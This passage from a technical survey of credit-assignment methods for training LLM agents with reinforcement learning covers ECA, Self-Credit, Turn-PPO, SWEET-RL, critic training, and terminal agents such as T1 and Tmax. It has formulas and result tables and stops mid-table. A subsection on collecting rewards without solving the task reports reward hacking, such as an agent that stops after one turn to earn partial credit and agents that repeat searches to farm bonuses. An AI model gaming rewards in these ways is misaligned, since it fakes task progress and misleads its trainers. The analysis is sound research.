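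Search agents rarely have a single correct sequence of queries. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, therefore score the documents a search finds instead of the query. Their method, ECA, needs the correct answer to each training question but no labels for useful documents. After each search, a frozen copy of the current model computes how probable the correct answer $y^*$, which has $L$ tokens, would be given only the question $x$ and the set of documents $D$ found so far:

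$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log \pi\left(y^*_\ell \mid x, D, y^*_{<\ell}\right)$$

With at most three searches, the raw credit for search $k$ in the better of the paper's two versions is the improvement from just before that search to the end:

$$U_k = \frac{\Phi(D_3) - \Phi(D_{k-1})}{6}$$

In one of the paper's examples, $\Phi$ starts at −8, rises to −4 after the first search, falls to −7 after the second returns misleading documents, and stays at −7 after the third. The three searches receive +0.17, −0.50 and 0. The second search's mistake reduces the first search's credit but leaves it positive.

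The code randomly splits a group of eight attempts into two halves and standardises each search's score against the scores of the same-numbered searches in the other half. It limits the result to between −2 and +2, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to the GRPO advantage for that search and the reasoning before it. A search that returns only documents the agent has already seen cannot receive a positive bonus.

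ECA therefore also compares an attempt's third search with other attempts' third searches. Measuring improvement from the attempt's own earlier documents removes only part of the unfairness. An agent that has already found everything it needs cannot gain anything from its third search. Suppose two of the four attempts in the other half gain 3 points of $\Phi$ on their third search and two gain nothing. The first agent's third search then scores −0.87 before scaling because the other agents had more left to find.

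The bonus of at most 0.2 is small compared with the outcome advantage. In a group of eight attempts with one success, each failure has an outcome advantage of −0.35, so even the best search in a failed attempt ends up at −0.15. The bonus reduces the penalty, but a useful search in a failed attempt gets positive credit only if all eight attempts fail. With the 3-billion-parameter model, 3,285 of 8,192 groups contained only failures, and ECA produced a signal in 97.8% of those.

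The table shows exact-match accuracy in per cent, averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | RLOO | GiGPO | ECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 37.2 | 35.4 | 37.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 40.6 | 41.1 | 42.6 |

ECA's 4.8-point lead over GRPO with the larger model probably overstates what the evidence signal contributes. RLOO, which has no such signal, beat GRPO by 2.7 points with the larger model but trailed it by 1.8 with the smaller one. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, so ECA's 1.5-point lead over GiGPO could be due to chance. All these runs used a small training set, and the larger model scored about six points lower with GiGPO than it did in Feng and colleagues' own experiments.

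The effect on behaviour is clearer with the smaller model. The share of attempts with a repeated query was 24% before training, 42% after GRPO and 25% after ECA. One question asked for the location of the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV. The GRPO agent entered the question as its query three times and answered "Cabo Verde". The ECA agent followed up with a search for Cabo Verde's location and correctly answered that it lies in the central Atlantic. Less repetition cannot explain the gain with the larger model, because repeated queries were more common under ECA (8.4%) than under GRPO (0.7%).

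An ablation shows that a signal in failed groups is not enough. When Wang and colleagues applied the credit only to the query and not to the reasoning before it, 98.0% of the all-failure groups still had a signal. Accuracy fell to 35.3%, below GRPO. (This ablation used the paper's other version of ECA, which limits the change at each search before adding them up and scored 38.1% in full.)

### Self-Credit: rescaling the outcome within the group

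ToolVerse and ECA require the correct tool calls or the correct answer during training. Hindsight methods such as HCAPO, from *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also evaluate earlier actions using information the agent did not have when it acted. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses only the final result and the agent's own account of which turns mattered.

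When its context fills up, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. After all attempts have finished, the training code looks for similar turns elsewhere in the group. Two searches match if they returned largely the same documents, regardless of when they took place, so the method does not compare turns by position. The advantage of a turn is the attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage multiplied by a weight:

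- In a successful attempt, a cited turn gets a weight above 1. The weight is higher if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a matching turn, and returns to 1 if a failed attempt cites one too.
- In a failed attempt, the weight can rise above 1, for a stronger penalty, if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite a matching turn.
- Every other turn in a failed attempt, and every uncited search in a successful one, keeps a weight of 1.

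Yin and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, where their trained agents took nearly 40 turns on average. The table shows accuracy in per cent over three seeds:

| Model | GRPO | SUPO | ECHO | Self-Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7 ± 2.4 | 32.1 ± 2.5 | 32.1 ± 3.0 | 40.6 ± 0.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33.3 ± 1.4 | 36.9 ± 4.6 | 41.4 ± 2.5 | 47.0 ± 2.1 |

GRPO could not compress its history, so part of Self-Credit's lead over it comes from better memory. SUPO is a closer baseline because it also writes summaries but gives every turn the same credit. Self-Credit beat it by 8.5 and 10.1 points. The test set has only 83 questions, so the 5.6-point lead over ECHO with the larger model amounts to fewer than five questions per run.

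When Yin and colleagues increased the credit of every cited turn in successful attempts without the group check, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.9%, below SUPO. Applying the group check to all turns instead of only the cited ones gave 27.7%. The method assumes that turns contribute to the outcome independently, which is doubtful when one search is useful only because of what an earlier one found.

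### Collecting rewards without solving the task

An agent trained on intermediate rewards will maximise them even when doing so doesn't help it solve the task. The clearest case so far is *EvoTrainer*'s software agent, which collected partial credit by stopping after one turn and solved nothing. T1's reward for partial completion carries a similar risk.

Search bonuses can encourage an agent to keep searching. In the 2026 version of their paper, Zeng and colleagues had a language model grade each search, with 0.1 for correct format and 0.3 for useful information. Because an agent could earn 0.4 repeatedly by repeating a successful search, they subtracted 0.1 for every search made so far. The first useful search then earns 0.3, the second 0.2 and the fourth nothing. Without this deduction, the number of searches became excessive or erratic and training suffered. Tripling the deduction also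 lowered accuracy, so its size needs tuning. Self-Credit had a similar problem without its stronger penalty for repeated failures. The 8-billion-parameter model searched excessively and did not commit to an answer, probably because cited turns earned extra credit, and accuracy fell from 40.6% to 26.5%.

ToolVerse gives a turn full marks if its calls include the required ones, so an agent can make unnecessary calls without penalty. The paper's experiments do not show an agent using this loophole.

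One way to keep an agent from gaming the bonus is to make it hard to earn twice. ECA's score depends only on which documents the agent has found, so the agent can't raise it by repeating a search or by writing a likely answer into its reasoning. Writing in a likely answer can raise the score in methods that compute the answer's probability from the whole transcript.

ECA also caps the bonus, which keeps it from outweighing the final result when some attempts succeed and others fail. The cap offers less protection when all attempts fail, because the outcome advantage is then zero and the bonus alone determines what the agent learns. ECA may also discourage a search that finds a necessary intermediate fact if the passage containing it doesn't make the final answer more probable.

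Self-Credit multiplies the outcome advantage without changing its sign, so positive credit depends on the final result and no citation can turn a failed attempt into a rewarded one. The drawback is that a good search in a failed attempt is still penalized, and the agent learns nothing from a group of eight failures, as in GRPO.

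## Turn-PPO and SWEET-RL: learned estimates for each turn

A critic trained on many tasks could give useful credit even when every attempt in a group fails, for example by assigning one attempt high values through turn 6 and a low value after a mistake at turn 7. Open projects dropped critics partly because critics performed badly on long responses, but later work traced much of that failure to how training code initialised and used them.

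### Why critics failed on long responses

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, identified two faults. The first was that training code commonly copied the initial critic from a reward model, which had learned to score only complete responses and tended to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's predictions therefore rose as a response got longer, even if the reasoning was not improving. GAE treats each rise as progress and adds later rises to the credit of earlier tokens, so early tokens looked better than they were. The model's responses became much shorter and less accurate.

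The second fault was that the final reward faded when $\lambda = 0.95$ applied to every token. PPO implementations often use the same $\lambda$ to build the critic's training target, so the critic learned the value of early tokens mainly from its own later predictions.

Yuan and colleagues fixed each fault separately. Value pretraining trains the critic to predict the final rewards of a frozen policy's responses before reinforcement learning starts. Decoupled GAE then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's target and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. Because the critic learns the value of early tokens directly from outcomes, the advantages can be computed from predictions a few dozen tokens apart and still reflect the final reward.

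The table shows the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AIME competition problems, with a context of 8,000 tokens:

| Method | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | – | 35.8 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
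| PPO with a pretrained critic | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |

The pretrained critic did worse than GRPO when it served only as a baseline ($\lambda = 1$). It did better than GRPO when the policy also bootstrapped from its predictions with $\lambda$ at 0.95 or 0.99, but slightly worse at 0.9. DeepSeek's earlier finding that PPO works better at $\lambda = 1$ than at 0.95 therefore probably depended on how well the critic was trained. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest run overfitted.

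They also write that decoupling adds no bias to the policy gradient, whatever value function the code uses. This holds for the prediction subtracted as a baseline, but when the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, the later predictions it bootstraps from can bias the gradient.

Better training doesn't guarantee an accurate critic. *VinePPO* (2024) reports that the accuracy of PPO's value network on reasoning tasks rose to only 65%, and that its errors grew at later steps. It suggests this is because early steps resemble the training data, while later ones are more varied and harder to generalise to. If so, agents would have the same problem, since their attempts diverge more with every turn.

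These methods also still need a second large network, the critic. But Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that a group method has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. If seven software agents finish in ten minutes and the eighth takes an hour, none of the eight can receive an advantage until the hour is up. A critic can evaluate each attempt as soon as it ends.

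### Turn-PPO: treating a whole turn as one action

Turn-level critics predate GRPO's spread to agents. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trained two turn-level estimates, the value of a state and the value of a particular response in that state. Both were learned by bootstrapping from stored interactions, which allowed old attempts to be reused. A separate token-level update then used the estimated advantage of each response as its reward. The paper claims about 100 times the sample efficiency of methods such as PPO that need fresh attempts for every update, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

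Turn-PPO is closer to ordinary PPO. The state is the full history up to the environment's latest reply, and the action is the model's entire response. The critic makes one prediction per turn, just before the model responds. GAE compares these predictions from turn to turn, and every token in a response receives the same advantage.

This changes how far the reward travels. Suppose an attempt has 20 turns of 250 tokens each, and $\lambda = 0.95$ with no discount:

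$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36, \qquad 0.95^{5000} \approx 4 \times 10^{-112}$$

With a decay of 0.95 per step, about 36% of the final reward reaches an action 20 turns earlier if each turn is one step. If each token is one step, effectively none of it reaches a token 5,000 tokens earlier. Li and colleagues found that token-level PPO needed both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ fixed at 1, which rules out bootstrapping. Turn-PPO worked best with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, which lets about 10% of the final reward reach an action 20 turns earlier.

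The same problem returns in tasks that last hundreds of turns. At $\lambda = 0.95$, less than 1% of the reward reaches an action 100 turns earlier, so credit for early actions would again depend almost entirely on the critic.

The table shows average rewards in WebShop and Sokoban, where "crash" means that training failed:

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
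| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B with long reasoning | Crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 3B | Crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 7B | Crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The clearest benefit is stability, which came mostly from the critic rather than the turn-level design. Token-level PPO remained stable in all three settings where GRPO crashed, although its critic served only as a baseline. Where GRPO was stable, the two performed almost equally. Turn-PPO raised the reward further, by 19% and 29% in Sokoban but by only 0.01 to 0.03 in WebShop. Li and colleagues do not report how much these averages vary between training runs.

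The comparison with GRPO is fairer in Sokoban than in WebShop, because in Sokoban both methods made 16 attempts at each of 32 puzzles per update. In WebShop, PPO made one attempt at each of 256 tasks, while GRPO made 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks, so PPO also trained on more varied tasks.

Turn-PPO's lead over token-level PPO could come from how it clips updates rather than from better credit assignment. It clips each response as a whole, using the product of the tokens' probability ratios. If each of 100 tokens becomes 0.3% more likely, each ratio is 1.003, well below the usual limit of 1.2, but their product is 1.35. Turn-PPO therefore clips far more often, and Li and colleagues say this prevents unstable updates. They also define a version of GRPO with turn-level clipping, but leave it out of the main comparison. Testing it would show how much of the improvement requires a critic.

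Turn-PPO also needs careful tuning of its learning rates. The critic's had to be 5 to 10 times the policy's, and Li and colleagues warn that even slight changes to either can make training unstable or cause it to fail.

### GRPO and PPO in classical control

Outside language models, researchers have enough compute to repeat such comparisons many times. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with PPO on five standard control tasks, using small networks trained from scratch and ten random seeds per setting. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot), driving a car out of a valley (MountainCarContinuous), and making two simulated bodies run or walk (HalfCheetah and Humanoid).

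PPO clearly beat GRPO on every task except CartPole, where methods without a critic often did better. PPO frequently reached the maximum score there and then got worse, which de Oliveira and colleagues attribute to too many updates and a lack of tuning. They also tried simpler baselines, such as a running average of past returns. These performed about as well as GRPO's, so comparing returns within the group had no clear advantage.

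In HalfCheetah, no critic-free method learned anything useful without a discount. GRPO did best with $\gamma = 0.9$. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that this is the only one of the five tasks in which an episode cannot end early. In CartPole, an episode ends when the pole falls, so episode length alone shows how well the agent did.

They conclude that long tasks require a critic, but the number of steps can't fully explain why, because a perfect CartPole episode lasts 500 steps, as long as the longest Acrobot episode. How soon a mistake affects the return may matter more.

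PPO also updated more often than GRPO in these experiments, an advantage unrelated to its baseline. It collected 128 steps from each of eight parallel environments before updating, while GRPO waited for complete episodes. With HalfCheetah's standard episodes of 1,000 steps, a budget of one million steps allows about 977 rounds of updates for PPO and 125 for GRPO. PPO can update before an episode ends because it bootstraps, using its critic to predict the remaining reward. This is a real benefit of bootstrapping, but it does not show that the critic assigns better credit. In further PPO runs, bootstrapping with short segments was essential in HalfCheetah and helpful in Acrobot, but it seemed to hurt in CartPole.

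The results transfer only partly to language agents. HalfCheetah gives a reward at every step, and GRPO credits each action with the whole episode's return, including rewards earned before the action. Those earlier rewards add noise that an outcome reward does not. The groups were also weaker than GRPO's usual ones because they combined episodes with different random starting states, which may be why groups of 8 generally did better than larger ones. Finally, a pretrained language model starts with sensible behaviour, which these networks lacked.

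### SWEET-RL: learning which turns separate success from failure

A critic has to predict the outcome from an unfinished attempt, which is hard when the attempt so far has not revealed what the task requires. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes this easier during training by giving the critic the reference solution, which the agent never receives.

SWEET-RL tests its method on ColBench, a benchmark of collaborative work. In the programming task, the agent gets a rough description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to ask a simulated colleague about the details before submitting its code. The colleague is a language model that can read the reference code. The reward is 1 if the function passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. In the design task, the agent writes a web page, and the reward measures the page's visual similarity to a reference page.

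SWEET-RL doesn't predict the chance of success. It learns a turn's advantage directly from pairs of past attempts at the same task, where one attempt scored higher than the other. Let $c$ be the reference solution, and let $A_\theta(o_t, a_t, c)$ be the estimated advantage of response $a_t$ after history $o_t$. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\sum_t A_\theta(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta\sum_t A_\theta(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\right)$$

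where + marks the better attempt, − marks the worse one, $\beta$ is a scaling constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the two totals into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to learn from paired comparisons.

The loss constrains only the totals, so the worse attempt can contain turns with positive advantages. For example, a failed conversation might open with a good question (advantage +0.5) and end with bad code (−0.9). Its total of −0.4 can still be well below that of the successful conversation. A single pair doesn't show which turn caused the failure, so the model has to learn this from patterns across thousands of pairs and from the reference solution.

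For the programming task, Zhou and colleagues use a second copy of the language model as the critic and give it the reference solution. They define a turn's advantage as the critic's log-probability minus the original model's, averaged over the turn's tokens. The critic has no new output layer and scores a response by predicting next tokens, as it learned to do in pretraining.

Once the critic is trained, the agent learns without any further conversations:

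1. From each stored history, the agent writes 16 candidate responses.
2. The critic ranks them using the reference solution.
3. The code picks one response at random from the top half and one from the bottom half.
4. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains directly on preferred and rejected responses, makes the first more likely relative to the second.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The design figures are win rates against GPT-4o's pages.

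| Method | Programming, success (%) | Design, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Imitating successful attempts | 28.2 | 38.6 |
| DPO on whole attempts | 34.4 | 42.8 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 | 48.2 |

GPT-4o also solved 40.4% of the programming tasks. SWEET-RL's six-point lead over DPO on whole attempts is unlikely to be due to chance in which tasks were chosen, because the test had 1,000 of them. Its lead in design is less certain because that test had only 500 tasks.

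In the programming ablations, the critic needed the reference solution to improve on DPO over whole attempts, which uses no critic. Without the reference solution, the agent solved only 31.2% of the tasks, fewer than with DPO. Replacing the log-probability score with a conventional output layer gave 36.2%. When the score was a sum over tokens instead of an average, responses became progressively shorter, and success fell to 3.6%. SWEET-RL also did worse than DPO on whole attempts with only 3,000 training samples, since the critic needs more data to become reliable.

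Zhou and colleagues did not compare SWEET-RL with GRPO or PPO, because both need fresh attempts and the study used only stored ones. Their results support assigning credit to individual turns, but they do not show that a critic would beat a group baseline in ordinary online training.

Ranking responses with hidden information can also reward lucky guesses. If one candidate asks how to handle an empty list and another guesses the right behaviour, the critic may prefer the guess because it matches the reference code. Asking would be the better habit, since the agent cannot reliably guess right on new tasks.

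### When hidden information leaves the gradient unbiased

A privileged critic, one that receives information the policy lacks, can avoid this risk if it serves only as a baseline. Venkatraman and colleagues give the condition. Let $z$ be the extra information and $b(s_t, z)$ the critic's prediction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,b(s_t, z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\;\middle|\; s_t\right] = 0 \quad \text{if } z \text{ is independent of } a_t \text{ given } s_t$$

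Once the history is known, the extra information must not help predict which action the agent will take. The action probabilities then still sum to one for every value of $z$, so the usual baseline argument applies.

A reference answer, a grading rubric or a hidden test suite meets this condition because it was fixed before the agent acted. The other attempts in the group and their rewards also meet it. The attempt's own later turns, test results and final reward do not meet it, because they depend on the action. In the extreme case, a critic that received the final reward could predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing.

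The guarantee also requires $\lambda = 1$ unless the critic is exact. The guarantee doesn't cover SWEET-RL, because its critic determines which responses the agent is trained to prefer.

In *Le Critique*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved Sudoku puzzles by filling in one cell per turn, with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. Each method used four attempts per puzzle. An ordinary critic did worse than the group mean, while a critic that received the solved grid did better than both. The ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge a half-filled grid, whereas the other critic only has to compare that grid with the solution.

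Suppose the agent succeeds in half of its attempts, and in one attempt it enters a wrong digit that it can't correct. The group baseline gives every later turn an advantage of −0.5, although those turns can't change the outcome. A critic that is given the solution predicts a reward of zero from then on, so those turns receive an advantage close to zero. The wrong move still gets a clear penalty, but because $\lambda$ is 1, the correct moves before it do too.

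The privileged critic also scored highest in the study's three single-turn comparisons, but by smaller margins. All these results are training rewards averaged over two or three seeds, so they do not measure how well the agents handled new tasks.

Venkatraman and colleagues offer a cheaper safeguard called TETHER, which mixes the two kinds of baseline:

$$b_t = (1-\rho)\, b^{\text{RLOO}} + \rho\, V(s_t)$$

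Here $b^{\text{RLOO}}$ is the average reward of the other attempts. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0 and moves towards whatever mixture best predicted the rewards in earlier batches. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks, but still trailed the group mean in Sudoku, even though $\rho$ ended highest there, which means the critic eventually became useful. Venkatraman and colleagues, who had pretrained the critic for only 20 steps, suggest that its poor predictions early in training had already set the agent back.

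Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, examined what else makes critics unstable. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, so any failure to reach nearly full reward suggested a problem with the training method. One fault was that the critic could predict values outside the range of possible rewards. If the maximum reward is 1 and the critic predicts 1.3, even a correct answer receives an advantage of −0.3. Limiting predictions to the possible range stabilised a run that had been unstable at $\lambda = 0.99$.

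Another fault was hard to notice because the critic appeared to explain almost all the variation in its training targets, even though policy training was unstable. Those targets were built partly from the critic's own predictions. Training it on the actual final rewards, as in decoupled GAE, improved stability and gave a more reliable measure of its accuracy. Qi and colleagues also stopped rescaling advantages to a fixed spread in each batch, because rescaling magnifies noise once the policy is nearly optimal and its true advantages are small.

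Their full method, BPCO, also adapts $\lambda$ to the length of the response. On a set of about 40,000 maths problems, BPCO with one response per problem beat Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per problem, using the same total number of responses. BPCO also beat Dr. GRPO on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and did about equally well on the untuned base version of that model. The comparison does not include the critic's memory and computation, and none of the tasks had multiple turns.

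Giving BPCO's critic the reference answer helped on the large problem set. On the small set, it sped up training, but accuracy on new problems peaked earlier and then declined. An unbiased gradient therefore does not protect against overfitting, because it raises reward on the training tasks more efficiently whether or not the result generalises.

The amount of hidden information available to a critic depends on the task. A software repair often comes with a correct patch and hidden tests, while an open-ended research question may have no reference answer. The critic can always use the other attempts in the group. On a single-turn program-reasoning task in *Le Critique*, a critic given three other responses and their rewards beat both the group mean and an ordinary critic. But if an agent's attempts run to 20,000 tokens each, three of them would add 60,000 tokens to the critic's input, and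 Venkatraman and colleagues warn that too much extra context can make its predictions worse.

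## Terminal agents trained with and without a critic

The practical argument for a critic is that it can supply a baseline for a single attempt at a task, whereas a group baseline requires several attempts. For an agent that works in a Linux terminal, each attempt needs its own sandbox, an isolated machine, and can run for an hour. Yang and colleagues at Tencent, who trained T1 with a critic, write that the group baseline's cost "is modest in single-turn settings and grows with the horizon". They support this with a short GRPO trial and three arguments about long tasks. But other teams have trained agents for similar work without a critic, and some of those agents improved a great deal.

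### T1's reward and critic

T1 started as a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active per token. Supervised training raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks, from 43.8% to 49.4%. Reinforcement learning continued from that checkpoint on 15,000 synthetic tasks. The agent can make more than 300 tool calls in one attempt, but its training attempts averaged only about 10 turns at the start and 21 at the end.

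Each task has a test program that reports every check separately. If the agent passes $P$ checks, its reward is

$$r = \frac{P}{20}$$

Passing 10 of 20 checks on a hard task therefore earns 0.5, and passing 2 of 4 on an easy one earns 0.1. Yang and colleagues rewarded the number of checks passed rather than the share because their harder tasks have more checks, and they wanted each check to represent a similar amount of work. The median task has four checks and the largest about 35. If the results of individual checks are missing, a solved task earns 1, five times the reward for passing every check on the median task. This reward can distinguish a partial solution from a complete failure, but it is a single number given at the end of the attempt, so it does not identify which turns helped.

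The critic is a second full-size copy of the model. Yang and colleagues trained it for one epoch on an earlier pool of 14,601 tasks, then gave it two rounds of recalibration before the main run. They list a learning rate of $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for the critic and $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ for the actor, the model that carries out the task, which is a ratio of 15. They also say the critic's rate was 30 times the actor's, but according to the appendix it is 30 times a base rate, and the actor's rate is twice that base rate.

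Each update used 512 tasks with one attempt at each. Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ were 1, so the critic served only as a baseline. Yang and colleagues say it distributes the reward over the attempt, but with these settings a good turn still receives a penalty if the attempt ends with fewer passing checks than the critic predicted.

### Better predictions without a higher reward

Explained variance measures how well a critic predicts returns. It compares the variance of the critic's errors with the variance of the returns themselves:

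$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

A perfect critic scores 1. When the score is below zero, subtracting the critic's prediction adds noise to the advantages. In an earlier run with no preparation, T1's critic started at −33.6 and scored below zero on 30 of the 58 recorded steps. The prepared critic never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

Improving the critic did not by itself improve the agent. In pilot runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate, and its explained variance became positive at step 30 instead of step 50. The reward stayed flat at every setting they tried. They concluded that the tasks and their tests were limiting progress, since a critic can only learn to predict the reward it is given. In the main run, the largest late gains coincided with the highest explained variance, but both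 could have increased with training time.

T1's high explained variance may also reflect the critic's ability to recognise tasks rather than judge turns. The number of checks differs widely between tasks, so a critic could explain much of the variation in reward from the prompt alone. A group mean also removes these differences between tasks. A more informative test would measure how well the critic ranks different attempts at the same task, or different points within one attempt.

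### The GRPO trial

Before settling on PPO, Yang and colleagues trained with GRPO on the same 15,000 tasks, with the same reward and computing budget. They scored two checkpoints:

| Training step | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.7% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 51.7% | 55.1–57.3% |
| 110 | – | 64.0% |

The range given for step 20 covers PPO's scores from step 20 to step 60. PPO reached 64.0% after three epochs, the highest score among the checkpoints that Yang and colleagues tested on the benchmark.

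The 12-point gap between GRPO's 51.7% and PPO's final 64.0% is between a GRPO run of 20 updates and a PPO run of 110. At step 10, GRPO had solved 46 of the 89 tasks and PPO had solved 50. Yang and colleagues report that repeated evaluations of a single checkpoint vary by about three tasks. The four-task difference at step 10 may therefore be real, but one run of each method is not enough to establish it.

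Yang and colleagues do not state the GRPO trial's group size or starting checkpoint. If it began from the supervised model at 49.4%, it had gained two solved tasks. They describe its training reward as fluctuating without a trend. That is a reasonable ground for a developer to abandon a method, but 20 updates are too few to show where the trial would have ended up. PPO's critic had already been trained on a full pass through the earlier pool. At one attempt per task, that preparation used about as many attempts as 28 updates of the main run. It is easier to justify if several runs share the critic, and T1's developers reused it in two.

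The reward may also have suited PPO better. Yang and colleagues wanted passing ten checks to count for more than passing two, but the version of GRPO they describe removes that weighting by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two attempts, passing 2 and 4 checks produces the same advantages as passing 5 and 15. Dr. GRPO would have kept the difference because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

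### Agents that improved without a critic

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained terminal agents with DPPO, a variant of GRPO that ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the generating program and the training program. DPPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Each update used 32 attempts at each of eight tasks, with up to 64 tool calls per attempt and a reward only for the final outcome. The attempts were at least as long as T1's, averaging 25 to 30 steps during training on the Tmax tasks.

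The table shows success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in per cent, with standard errors over three trials:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.9 ± 0.4 | 5.3 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 15.5 ± 1.5 | 24.6 ± 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.5 ± 1.7 | 29.6 ± 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 43.6 ± 1.9 | 43.9 ± 1.6 |

The 9-billion-parameter agent also improved on software repairs outside its training tasks, from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified. The 27-billion-parameter model did not measurably improve on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which Ivison and colleagues attribute to its strong starting point.

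Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Ivison and colleagues made them more stable with three changes that don't involve a critic: computing the model's output layer at higher numerical precision, enlarging the groups and improving the sandboxes. To their surprise, reducing noise from the sandboxes could make the difference between a collapse at step 300 and smooth training to step 1,000.

T1 can be roughly compared with Tmax because its critic first trained on a pool of 14,601 tasks that is an earlier version of the Tmax data. Training on that pool with PPO and a reward of 1 or 0 raised the 122-billion-parameter base model from 43.8% to 47.2%, a gain of three benchmark tasks. The 27-billion-parameter Tmax model started at almost the same level and gained nothing measurable without a critic. The two experiments used different models and different software for running the agent, so they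 are weak evidence about which estimator is better. They do suggest that a model that already solved 44% of the benchmark had little left to learn from these tasks.

The earlier pool was also flawed. Ivison and colleagues audited it with a language model, which flagged overly weak tests in 76.4% of the tasks and leaked answers in another 10.9%. After repairs, the 9-billion-parameter model reached 29.6% instead of 27.3%. Bad tests may therefore partly explain T1's disappointing run with a binary reward. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this run differed from their main run in its tasks, starting model and handling of experts as well as its reward.

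*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a coding agent trained with IPA, a method that builds on REINFORCE and has no value function. IPA assigns credit to "interaction chunks", stretches of an attempt that each end in a tool call, instead of to single tokens. ROME solved 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified and 24.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Those scores reflect the whole training process, which included 800 billion tokens of further pretraining and about a million supervised examples. Reinforcement learning then used only about 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty, selected from 60,000 candidates. ROME shows that a capable coding agent can be trained without a critic, but its results are not evidence for giving every turn the same credit, since IPA assigns credit by chunk.

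Not all methods based on PPO use a critic. LOOP, a 2025 method for AppWorld, combines PPO's clipping with RLOO's leave-one-out baseline. According to *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), LOOP is identical to RLOO when training makes only one update from each batch. That paper trains its own AppWorld agents with LOOP, using one update per batch, and rewards them for the share of tests they pass, so partial solutions receive some reward without a critic.

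Long-horizon search agents can use the same baseline. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) describes a search agent trained with a modified RLOO and a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. Its training code excludes some failed attempts, including those that hit a server error, grew too long or reached the turn limit. This stabilises training but also removes the penalty for searching aimlessly until the turns run out.

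### SAO: a critic for asynchronous training

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer comparison than T1's. Asynchronous training generates attempts and updates the model at the same time, so a slow attempt may come from an outdated version of the model. Group methods make this worse because finished attempts have to wait for the rest of their group. The proposed method, SAO, makes one attempt per task and trains on it as soon as it ends.

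Hou and colleagues pretrained the critic heavily and updated it twice for every policy update. They froze its attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, because their gradients had been unstable. They also used a stricter clipping rule that discards any token whose probability ratio falls above or below a fixed range. They applied the same rule to GRPO, which makes the comparison more informative. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The first four benchmarks are maths problems that the agent solves with Python, and the last is software repair with up to 300 turns.

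| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GRPO, stricter clipping | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 53.3 | 54.8 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 53.3 | 55.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
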